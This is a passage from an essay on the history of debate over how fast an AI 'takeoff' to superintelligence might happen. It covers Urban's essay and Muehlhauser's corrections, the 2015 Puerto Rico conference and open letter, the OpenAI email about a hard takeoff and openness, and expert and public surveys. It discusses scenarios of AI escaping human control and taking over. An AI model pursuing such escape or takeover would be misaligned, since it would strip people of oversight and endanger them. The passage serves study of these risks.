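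Urban described a transition within two years as "an almost-immediate intelligence explosion". But that range includes many takeoffs slow enough for people to notice and respond to, so the 10% did not estimate the chance of a takeoff lasting only hours. It was the median probability given, not a share of experts, which means that at least half of those who answered gave a probability of 10% or less. Urban's essay therefore included good evidence that most experts did not expect the kind of takeoff described in its most vivid passages.

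### Muehlhauser's corrections

Muehlhauser worked at MIRI, which had promoted the idea of an intelligence explosion for longer than almost anyone. He welcomed the essay and wrote that he agreed with it in general. He was especially grateful for the passage about evil machines, because he was tired of clearing up that confusion, "even for many AI scientists". But he also corrected more than two dozen passages across the two posts.

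Muehlhauser's most relevant correction here concerned Urban's claim that many thinkers in the field considered a very quick passage from human-level AI to superintelligence likely. Muehlhauser replied that this was true but "still a minority position", and pointed to the survey figures in Urban's own second post. Both statements can be right, since a minority may still be many people, but a general reader would be unlikely to infer from "many" that most experts disagreed.

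He also objected to the 90-minute story. He argued that much of intelligence comes from interacting with the world, and that an AI may have to wait for a slow natural process to finish before it can learn from the result. For a fast computer, even a one-second experiment is slow. Kelly had made a similar argument against Bostrom, but here it came from an organisation that took the intelligence explosion seriously.

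Muehlhauser made two further corrections about self-improvement. Urban had claimed that most current models for reaching human-level AI involved an AI improving itself, and Muehlhauser asked who said so. He expected self-improvement to account for most or all progress after human level, but thought human engineers would do most of the work until shortly before then. Urban had also written that many organisations were trying to build AI that could improve on its own. Muehlhauser answered that, unless Urban just meant machine learning, almost nobody was working on this because it was too far beyond what anyone could do. In his account, people would do years of visible engineering before an intelligence explosion, while Urban's version suggested that one might begin in any office with a promising program.

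Urban had worried that secret projects could develop AI unmonitored. Muehlhauser suggested that outsiders could watch for such projects by tracking about 500 researchers, a list that would probably include the 150 most talented in the world. Physicists had similarly noticed when colleagues stopped presenting work on nuclear fission. He doubted that tracking researchers would still be feasible in 30 to 60 years, when serious projects would be more numerous.

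Many of the other corrections removed support from the Kurzweil half of the essay:

- Urban wrote that scientists had emulated the brain of a flatworm. Muehlhauser answered, "No we haven't."
- Urban reported optimistic estimates that scientists could reverse-engineer the brain by 2030. Muehlhauser suspected that approximately no neuroscientists believed this.
- Urban thought more had changed between 1985 and 2015 than in the previous 30 years. Muehlhauser said this might be true of information technology but was heavily disputed for technology as a whole.
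- Urban said Kurzweil had a good record of correct predictions. Muehlhauser pointed out that the 86% success rate behind this was Kurzweil's own assessment, and that independent graders had found a much lower one.

In one correction, Muehlhauser said that artificial neural networks were probably a poor example of the brain-inspired insights that human-level AI would need, because they resembled the brain only in the most basic sense. The resemblance is still loose, but neural networks became the basis of the leading AI systems of the 2020s.

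Muehlhauser also thought Urban's essay understated how pessimistic the worried experts were, since many of them were roughly 65% to 85% confident that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. He rejected the idea that developers could build a powerful system first and make its goals safe afterwards. He imagined a security expert who has three years to make Microsoft Windows impossible to hack. The expert says it can't be done because nobody designed Windows for that, but succeeds only by building on decades of work by other teams. In 2017, Muehlhauser added a note that this view of AI was contentious. If he was right, a takeoff lasting three years, which is soft by Vinge's definition and moderate by Bostrom's, could still leave too little time to make the system's goals safe.

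### Paul Ford and the magazines

Magazines also gave the subject more space. Paul Ford wrote about it in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2015, and in November *The New Yorker* ran Raffi Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom.

Ford kept more distance from the argument than Urban did. Longreads (2015), a site that recommends long articles, reprinted a passage in which a computer would "in short order" be able to design its own hardware. Ford called this kind of forecast "sunny optimism", then quoted its "exact opposite", Hawking's warning about the end of the human race and Musk's tweet about the boot loader. Like Urban, he contrasted hope with fear. "In short order" could mean a weekend or ten years, and neither warning gave a duration.

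Readers who found Ford through other publications could get quite different impressions of him. The passage in Longreads featured Hawking and Musk. *Do we really need to worry about artificial intelligence?*, in the popular science magazine *Cosmos*, called the article a "reality check" and reported that Ford suggested there was nothing to worry about yet. It also quoted Bostrom, who wished there was "less of a rush" because translating ethics into algorithms would take time. "Yet" and "rush" refer to the years before human-level AI, not to the takeoff.

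Urban's readers were more likely than Ford's to come away with a definite figure for takeoff speed, though probably a wrong one. Anyone who remembered the staircase or Turry would have thought of a takeoff in hours, and might have assumed that experts expected this too. The survey figures would have corrected that impression, but only for readers who worked out what they implied. Ford's readers had less reason to believe in either a hard or a gradual takeoff, because the passages that other sites passed on did not cover takeoff speed.

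## The Puerto Rico conference and the founding of OpenAI, 2015

Less than three weeks before Tim Urban published the first part of his essay, several of the people he wrote about met in Puerto Rico to discuss an intelligence explosion. The founders of DeepMind, researchers from Google and Microsoft, and Elon Musk, who could pay for research, also attended. By the end of the year, Musk had helped found OpenAI, a new AI laboratory. Within weeks, its founders were privately discussing what a hard takeoff would mean for their plan to give their work away.

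### The conference in San Juan

The conference ran from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), no journalists attended, and nobody could share a speaker's statements without permission. The caption to the group photograph names nearly 80 people, including Hanson, Yudkowsky, Vinge, Bostrom, Christiano and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google. The organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind, as well as Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel in 2009.

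On Sunday morning, speakers discussed how and when people might create human-level AI. The organisers left questions about what would happen next for a three-hour session that afternoon, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Musk and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn gave talks, and the panel included Vinge, Yudkowsky and DeepMind's Shane Legg. The programme listed questions about likely outcomes, containing an AI and whether "friendly AI" was possible, but none about how long an explosion would last. Hanson, who had been disputing claims about speed since 1998, appears in the programme only on Saturday's panel about the economy.

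Because of the confidentiality rule, little is known of what the speakers said about the speed of takeoff. The institute posted slides from the other three talks in the session but none from Musk's. In *Wired*, McMillan (2015) opened *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* with Musk taking the stage and explained an intelligence explosion as an "uncontrolled hyper-leap in the cognitive ability of AI". "Hyper-leap" suggests a sudden jump, but the definition leaves out Good's mechanism, in which machines design better machines.

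A forecast from the conference later reached general readers through an article that Pressenza reposted. According to the article, most of the AI researchers there had guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. It added that safety research might take decades, so people should start now. This argument rests on the arrival date, so it applies whether takeoff is fast or slow.

### The letter and the document attached to it

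The conference also led to an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories called for research to ensure that increasingly capable AI systems do what people want. They wrote that AI research was "progressing steadily" and that its benefits might include an end to disease and poverty. They described the dangers only as "potential pitfalls". On 11 January, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, counted more than 70 signatories. The total eventually passed 11,000.

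The words "intelligence explosion", "superintelligence" and "takeoff" do not appear in the letter. The signatories did describe one feedback loop, a "virtuous cycle" in which small improvements in AI are worth large sums of money and so attract more investment. Because people still do the research in this loop, it is much closer to ordinary economic growth than to a machine that redesigns itself.

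In *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, the document attached to the open letter of the same title, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) listed research topics for the near and long term. In the 23 January version, the phrase "intelligence explosion" first appears on the eighth page, in the last topic before the conclusion. They explained it as "rapid, sustained self-improvement" and gave no duration.

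"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the paper that accompanied the open letter, avoids predicting an intelligence explosion. It says that other projects had named research on the possibility as "potentially valuable", then quotes the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism" and its request for a better definition. A second quotation, from a long-term study of AI at Stanford University, consists mostly of questions about whether a loss of control is possible and how it might come about. Both quotations come from documents that Horvitz wrote or co-wrote, though a reader might have taken them for independent opinions. Horvitz also helped to organise the conference and signed the letter.

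Earlier in the document, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark discussed self-improvement without the dramatic name. They described systems that "modify, extend, or improve themselves, possibly many times in succession", and cited Good's 1965 paper. They were concerned with verification, which means proving that a system will behave as intended. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly prove that a similar system is reliable. An AI might therefore be unable to prove that its successor is safe before switching it on, and the same difficulty would return with every new version. People could test each version in other ways during a gradual takeoff, but they would not have time to do so during a hard one.

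"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" compared the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. To justify the work, the chance that AI would come to surpass people at most cognitive tasks only had to be "non-negligible". The paper also noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. The insurance comparison is a good reason for a modest budget, and even someone who thought a hard takeoff impossible could accept it.

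### Who could sign

Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed the letter, but so did Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, whose doubts *Popular Science* reported in January. The letter left out takeoff speed, which probably helped it get LeCun's and Bengio's signatures. If it had warned of a takeoff within days, they would have had to endorse a claim they doubted or refuse to sign.

That is an inference from the wording and the names, and there are other explanations. The organisers were some of the most respected people in the field, and few researchers would oppose their call for more research in it. In February, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) described the letter in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* as a call for the "robust and beneficial development" of AI. He had been at the conference, and his phrase is broad enough for people who disagreed completely about takeoff to accept.

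The letter was so broad that a signature did not show whether someone expected a takeoff to be hard, gradual or impossible. The caution did not satisfy every critic. In the published version of the research document, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) added that people had called their agenda "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously contest".

The letter helped explain Musk's next step, a $10 million donation to the institute to fund research on keeping AI beneficial. In Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he pointed to "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" and said he agreed with them. He had recommended Bostrom's book months earlier, so he hardly needed the letter to convince him, but the signatures let him present the gift as support for mainstream researchers.

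According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the institute then invited researchers to apply for the money. A news report on the website of the Oxford Martin School said that 37 projects received funding, including a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control" and a $1.5 million research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run. Its headline, *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, revived the image of an evil machine, which the letter had avoided.

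### OpenAI's case for sharing

Musk was also discussing AI with Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email of 25 May 2015 in which Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Who develops AI first matters much more if the leader can quickly pull away from everyone else, but Altman did not mention speed in this passage.

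The two men became co-chairs of OpenAI, which they announced in December. The founders said in plain language that they wanted to develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" and to spread it as broadly and evenly as possible. In an article listed by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015), the philosopher Patrick Lin asked who would decide what counted as a good outcome. Readers could understand this question about power and values without knowing any theory of takeoff.

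Altman and Musk explained the plan further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Musk said they thought it was probably good to have many AIs rather than a few. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence and promised that anything the group developed would be "available to everyone". When Levy asked whether this would help a "Dr. Evil", Altman answered that many AIs would work together to stop the occasional bad actor. He considered this much safer than having "a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else".

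This is a local takeoff in everyday words. Altman did not say how long it would take for one AI to get so far ahead, but his answer to Levy depends on it, because the many AIs can restrain a bad one only if they are roughly as capable. A few well-meaning projects could contain a hostile one in a gradual takeoff, but in a hard takeoff they could not contain a project that was even a few months ahead.

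### "Should AI Be Open?"

On 17 December 2015, Scott Alexander focused on that weakness in *Should AI Be Open?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. It begins with a story in which rich and educated people in the 1920s worry that one country will get a monopoly on nuclear weapons. They find a design that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T car, although a small mistake will destroy half the world. To prevent the monopoly, they send instructions to every household, and within a week somebody in each hemisphere has made the mistake.

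Alexander thought "Dr. Evil" was the wrong person to worry about, because a villain who can control a superintelligence has already solved the hardest problem. He described a race between "Dr. Good", who tests an AI until he is confident that it is safe, and "Dr. Amoral", who has the advantage because he skips the tests to finish first. Dr. Good can still win if the best researchers join him and keep their discoveries secret. If he publishes them, Dr. Amoral can download the design and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person in the world decides how fast AI develops.

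Whether sharing is worth this risk depends on the speed of the takeoff. Alexander expected that if AI improved slowly, there would be many systems of similar ability, which people could adjust until they worked well. The main question would then be who controlled them, and OpenAI's plan would make sense. In a hard takeoff, too little time would pass between the first useful AI and the point at which nobody really "has" the AIs.

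He defined a hard takeoff as "a subjective discontinuity in the function mapping AI research progress to intelligence", meaning that a little more research produces an enormous gain in ability. In his example, an AI is as intelligent as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has proved a famous mathematical conjecture and begun building a ring around the sun. The definition concerns how sudden the gain is. The example starts far below human level and takes a month, which is slower than Yudkowsky's hours or days.

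Alexander's takeoff does not need recursive self-improvement either. He guessed that the difficult design work might be finished at about the intelligence of a cow, after which programmers could reach human level by simulating more neurons and superintelligence by "adding another zero". Evolution had taken twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands more to reach people with nuclear weapons. He thought human intelligence was limited by constraints that computers don't have, such as how large a head can fit through the birth canal.

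The example of spears and nuclear weapons is weak, because human brains changed little over most of the time between the two. The main change was in shared knowledge, which Hanson had emphasised in arguing against Yudkowsky. The point about neurons is better, although Bengio's example of whales and elephants weakens it. Typing a zero also does not supply the roughly tenfold increase in computing power that the larger simulation would need.

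Alexander's most useful contribution was to consider takeoff speed together with how hard an AI is to control.

| | AI is easy to control | AI is hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual takeoff | sharing stops one owner from gaining too much power | not discussed separately |
| Hard takeoff | sharing arms Dr. Evil | sharing lets Dr. Amoral cause a disaster |

He thought the benefit in the first box was small, because governments break up monopolies and rivals copy successful software. An AI's owner could overpower a government only if the AI improved too quickly for officials to notice and respond, which would be a hard takeoff. The remedy OpenAI's founders proposed therefore works mainly in a gradual takeoff, although the danger they feared arises mainly in a hard one. Altman's answers to Levy did not resolve this mismatch.

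An AI could improve slowly and still be hard to control. In that case, outsiders could study a published system and find its faults while it was still weak, but nobody could recall the copies if the faults turned out to be serious. So gradual takeoff alone does not make publication safe.

The Future of Life Institute put Alexander's essay on its website, and the argument continued through 2016. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) defended openness by considering how much computing power the first human-level AI would require. Alexander's scenario is open to challenge on this point because it gives Dr. Amoral a supercomputer. If the first such AI needs far more hardware than most people can buy, far fewer people could use a published design to do harm. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) found openness mostly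 beneficial in the short term and its later effects complex. That August, Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that people who worked on AI safety still disagreed about openness.

### The "hard takeoff scenario"

On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a rocket. *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), from Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that publishes emails from court records, reproduced the exchange. Hassabis wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and that there were good arguments that it was "actually very dangerous". He linked to Alexander's essay for the argument and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Hassabis ran a competing laboratory, so he may have had other reasons to object to OpenAI's plan.

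Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever, who had left Google to help found OpenAI. Sutskever answered, "The article is concerned with a hard takeoff scenario." He accurately summarised its argument that if a hard takeoff occurs, and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then sharing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to build an unsafe AI. He did not dispute the argument or estimate how likely a hard takeoff was.

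His solution was for OpenAI to change its policy as it got closer to building AI, when, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once someone had built it, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". About five minutes later, Musk sent a one-word reply, "Yup", with Altman and their co-founder Greg Brockman copied in.

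Alexander had hoped that OpenAI's leaders had some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly, and Sutskever's plan was a rough version of one. The plan would work only if the company could tell when AI was close. In a gradual takeoff, the company would have plenty of warning from increasingly capable systems. The hard takeoff that Vinge described in 2005 has no obvious precursors, so OpenAI might still be publishing when the takeoff began. Even with some warning, what it had already published would remain available, and in Alexander's example a careless rival needs only the basic design and enough hardware.

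The email also differs from what the founders had told the public weeks earlier. Altman had promised to share everything and had warned of a single, immensely powerful AI. In private, Sutskever called the danger a hard takeoff and expected OpenAI to stop sharing its science. Nobody on the thread asked what the term meant. But one email about an essay that had used and defined the term does not show that OpenAI's founders normally used it or that they expected a hard takeoff.

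The exchange became public after Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. On 5 March 2024, OpenAI (2024) published several emails to show that he had never expected it to give away its most advanced technology. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison quoted the sentence about a hard takeoff on his blog (Willison, 2024). In the main text of its post, OpenAI quoted only the passage between that sentence and the remark about recruitment. Fortune (2024) also quoted the lines about being less open and not sharing the science. People who read only the main text of OpenAI's post could learn that its founders had planned to become more secretive, but not that Sutskever had been answering an argument about a hard takeoff.

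## What specialists and the public believed, in surveys

In surveys from around the start of 2015, most of the AI researchers who answered thought it unlikely that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years. People who went to conferences on building human-level AI thought it somewhat more likely, and the few who had studied takeoff for years disagreed with one another. The open letter of January 2015 does not show how fast its signatories expected a takeoff to be. Evidence about the public is much thinner, and it mostly concerns whether AI will be good or bad, not how quickly it will improve.

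### Four groups of experts, 2012–2013

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom described the survey Tim Urban had quoted in his essay. Between November 2012 and May 2013, they sent a short questionnaire to four groups. The first had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where many participants were critical of large claims about progress. The second had attended conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a field whose researchers want AI research to return to its original goal of broad, human-like ability. The other two were the members of the Greek AI association and 100 of the most cited authors in AI.

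Müller and Bostrom avoided familiar terms such as "singularity", which might have linked the survey to a particular camp. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents had to assume that such a machine would exist one day, then estimate the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of its arrival, and within 30 years. The question therefore covers how long a takeoff would last, regardless of when it started. The table gives the median answers.

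| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 5% | 55% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 10% | 75% |

The AGI group supplied 42% of the replies and raised the combined figures. Urban's readers saw an overall median of 75% for the 30-year question, but three of the four groups had medians between 50% and 60%.

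To be consistent, respondents could not give a hard takeoff a higher probability than their two-year answer. That limit was 15% for the median AGI participant and 5% for the median highly cited author. Across all respondents, the mean two-year answer was 19%, nearly twice the median, because some people gave much higher figures. On average, the AGI participants gave a 24% chance that the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe, and the most cited authors gave 8%.

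None of the four groups was made up of people who studied takeoff, although the AGI group came closest. The specialists in takeoff were too few to survey, and they disagreed. Hanson calculated in 2008 that his estimate and Yudkowsky's differed by a factor of more than ten, while the two-year medians of the AGI participants and the most cited authors differed by a factor of three.

How Müller and Bostrom recruited people may have affected the results. They had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, and their invitation to the most cited authors mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the first conference, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, to find out whether other sceptics had stayed away,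 but only three answered, which is too few to tell.

Computer scientists disagreed about the risk of machines taking control long before anyone used the word "takeoff". Around 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, according to Müller and Bostrom. Of those who answered a question about an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

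### The intelligence-explosion question since 2016

A larger survey reached researchers with less connection to the debate. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of them replied. Some of these saw a short version of the argument for an intelligence explosion and judged how likely it was to be broadly correct:

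| Judgement | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Half of the researchers surveyed leaned against the argument and 29% leaned towards it. They were much less united than *Popular Science* had suggested in a 2015 headline claiming that AI researchers "know better" than Bill Gates.

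The 29% were not all endorsing a hard takeoff. In the version of the question that AI Impacts published for 2023, AI systems do nearly all research and development, which speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI. This feedback loop takes effect "over a short period (less than 5 years)". Someone who expects a gradual takeoff lasting four years could agree with this description.

Grace and colleagues also asked more directly about speed. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks two years after high-level machine intelligence, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. Müller and Bostrom's overall result was also 10%, but the two figures measure different things because they use different starting points. Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and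 more cheaply than human workers. Such machines would already be well past the typical worker in most professions, so part of the takeoff may be over before the two years begin.

When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about when high-level machine intelligence, or something similar, would arrive, a third answered "a little" or "very little", and only 8% answered "a great deal". Respondents also read an argument by Stuart Russell about the risks of highly advanced AI. About 70% thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought that working on the problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. This resembles Andrew Ng's position in 2015 that the danger might be real but was too distant to work on productively.

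According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2016 study was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, and the research group repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) kept the earlier wording of the question about the argument so that the answers could be compared, and found the results "remarkably stable since 2016". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the corresponding estimates of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive.

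| Survey | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median judgement of the explosion argument | Median chance of vastly better AI 2 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 41–60% | 10% |
| 2022 | 2059 | 41–60% | 10% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 41–60% | 10% |
| 2024 | 2042 | – | – |

Between 2016 and 2023, researchers' expected arrival date for AI moved 14 years earlier, but they did not come to expect a faster takeoff. Their median answers about what would happen after arrival stayed the same, except that the median chance of vastly better AI within 30 years was 50% in one round and 60% in the other two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* concludes that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave the idea "substantial credence".

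The stability could partly be due to who took part. The 2016 survey covered authors from two conferences, while the 2024 survey covered people who had published at any of five conferences or in one journal. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 of them, about 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because these companies now publish less. In 2023, each participant received only one of the three questions about an explosion, so different people judged the argument and estimated the two-year probability.

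AI Impacts published the 2024 results in September 2026. Portfolio's report covers the arrival date and the chance of disaster but gives no figure for the intelligence-explosion question. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. This increase does not show that researchers expected a faster takeoff, because a slow takeoff could also lead to such a disaster.

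The answers were also hard to reconcile. In the 2024 survey, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2098. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 round, the blogger Zvi asked whether researchers really expected to have AI that was better at everything "and then effectively sit on that for several generations". Respondents to the 2016 survey similarly expected machines to be better at every task in 45 years, but thought it would take at least 80 years to automate the job of AI researcher.

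Different people answered each question, so perhaps nobody contradicted themselves, but the inconsistency matters for takeoff because Good's argument begins when machines can do AI research. If researchers did not realize that "every task" included their own work, their low estimates for the following two years may be weak evidence of what they would think after considering the argument.

### The experts in 2025 and 2026

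More recent evidence suggests that researchers disagree partly according to where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and the largest AI companies. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers. The company researchers may know more about how much AI already helps with research, but they may also be influenced by colleagues who tend to believe in rapid progress. Twenty-five interviews are too few to separate these explanations.

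Some prominent sceptics have at least moved towards treating the question as urgent. Chan's co-authors on the 2026 paper about an intelligence explosion include Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the AAAI panel that recorded "overall skepticism" in 2009, and Yoshua Bengio, who suggested in 2015 that AI research might hit a wall. The paper's title is a "what if" question, so co-authorship does not show that either man now expects an explosion.

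Specialists have become much more alarmed. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, November 2026) quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as saying that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen "in 2027 after all". It also quoted Paul Christiano, who had long argued for a continuous build-up. He saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. His alarm shows that a person can expect AI to improve gradually and still fear what it will do soon.

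Mother Jones chose these quotations from the most alarmed voices in what it called "a small world", but reported that most people even there thought the extreme risks were years away, not months. The most influential new evidence was a report in which the research group METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders could not check this because Anthropic withheld the most important data. Even if the pace had doubled once, that would not show that more doublings will follow, which was the question Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about.

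Another recent survey is weaker but touches on self-improvement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 26% said that AI which improves itself with little human help already existed, and another 21% expected it within two years. About 22% said that AGI already existed, but only 6% said the same of superintelligence. At least one in seven of the researchers therefore thought AI had reached human level but had not yet gone far beyond it. Unless they thought AGI had arrived in the previous few days, their answers imply a takeoff longer than that.

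### News coverage as a substitute for public opinion

Researchers have used newspapers to estimate what the public thought about AI before there was regular polling on it. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examined more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016. Fast and Horvitz collected over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers per paragraph to rate how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic it was, and to mark any hopes or concerns from a fixed list.

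Articles about AI became much more common from late 2009. Throughout the thirty years, there were two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones. The share of AI articles in which the fear of losing control of AI appeared more than tripled between the 1980s and recent years, but the fear was still rare, and the workers found it in only 231 places in the whole collection.

These counts are approximate. Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if at least one of the three workers had chosen it. They tested this rule on military uses of AI, where about 80% of the labels were correct. They then applied it to the other topics, but "loss of control" may have been easier or harder to recognise than military uses.

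The list of concerns also left out takeoff speed. Its examples of losing control were Skynet and the film *Ex Machina*. Separate categories covered a good and a bad singularity, with immortality as an example of the good kind. An article about an AI that escaped control in an afternoon would have received the same label as one about people handing decisions to AI over fifty years. The study can therefore show that fear of AI became more common in the news, but not whether readers were learning to expect a hard takeoff.

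Newspaper coverage also doesn't directly measure public opinion. To check whether the trend extended beyond the *Times*, Fast and Horvitz trained a program to recognise fears about loss of control, ran it on five years of Reddit posts, and found a similar rise between 2010 and 2015. This is useful support, but people who discuss AI on Reddit are hardly typical of the public either.

### What polls of the public have measured

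Fast and Horvitz mention two early polls, from the British Science Association in 2015 and the television programme *60 Minutes* in 2016. The Association reported in its headline that one in three people believed the rise of AI threatened humanity. People could believe this whatever speed of takeoff they expected, and they may have been thinking of weapons or unemployment rather than superintelligence. According to Fast and Horvitz, the polls showed more optimism than pessimism but "increasing existential fear". They also note that nobody had repeated the polls over time, so the polls alone could not show an increase.

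By 2025, the American public was much gloomier about AI than experts were. In a Pew Research Center survey cited by Portfolio, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of adults. The public also tended to expect slower progress. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which compares forecasts from different groups, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of cases. Experts thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

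People can therefore be more worried about AI than experts are while expecting it to advance more slowly, so anyone who infers beliefs about takeoff from fear of AI is likely to be wrong.

Estimates of AI risk vary with who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in the 40–60% range. The median AI researcher had given 5% in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event about this risk, and its question added the condition that AI development continue "unimpeded", so the result is weak evidence about the general public's views. It also concerns how likely a disaster is, not how fast AI would improve.

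None of these polling figures measures how long people expect a takeoff to last. The gap between specialists and the public on that point is inferred from what the public could read and hear, such as Hawking's remark about an "ever increasing rate" or Urban's staircase. This is reasonable, because most coverage gave no duration and the most vivid accounts gave a very short one. But readers may have forgotten the details, disbelieved them or never thought about them.

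### What a good question would ask

Müller and Bostrom's question is a good starting point because it defines the start and end of the takeoff and avoids technical terms. A version for the public might read: "Suppose that one day a computer system can do most jobs as well as a typical person. How long after that, if ever, will a system do most jobs far better than any person?" Respondents could choose hours or days, weeks or months, one to ten years, more than ten years, or never. These options would distinguish a takeoff lasting an afternoon from one lasting twenty months, which Müller and Bostrom's two cut-off points could not.

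Surveys should let people divide 100 percentage points among the answers instead of choosing one. Otherwise, someone who gives a hard takeoff a 20% chance would look the same as someone who considers it impossible. Surveys should also include a "don't know" option. If a third of published AI researchers had thought little about when such machines might arrive, most of the public has probably never considered what would happen next. Forcing them to answer would create opinions they didn't have.

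Survey questions should ask respondents what they themselves expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, including AI that compresses years of research into days or weeks. The experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would later say that this scenario best matched reality. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, could have given a similar answer. The institute corrected its description after criticism.

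Surveys should ask separately about the arrival date, whether one project would pull far ahead, and whether the result would be good or bad. Pollsters could vary the order of these questions to see whether thinking about disaster first makes people expect a faster takeoff. They could also begin with an open question. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 51% gave extinction or a similarly severe outcome at least a 10% chance. These findings are compatible, since a researcher can consider a danger fairly likely but worry more about something else.

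## What follows for explaining AI risk to the public

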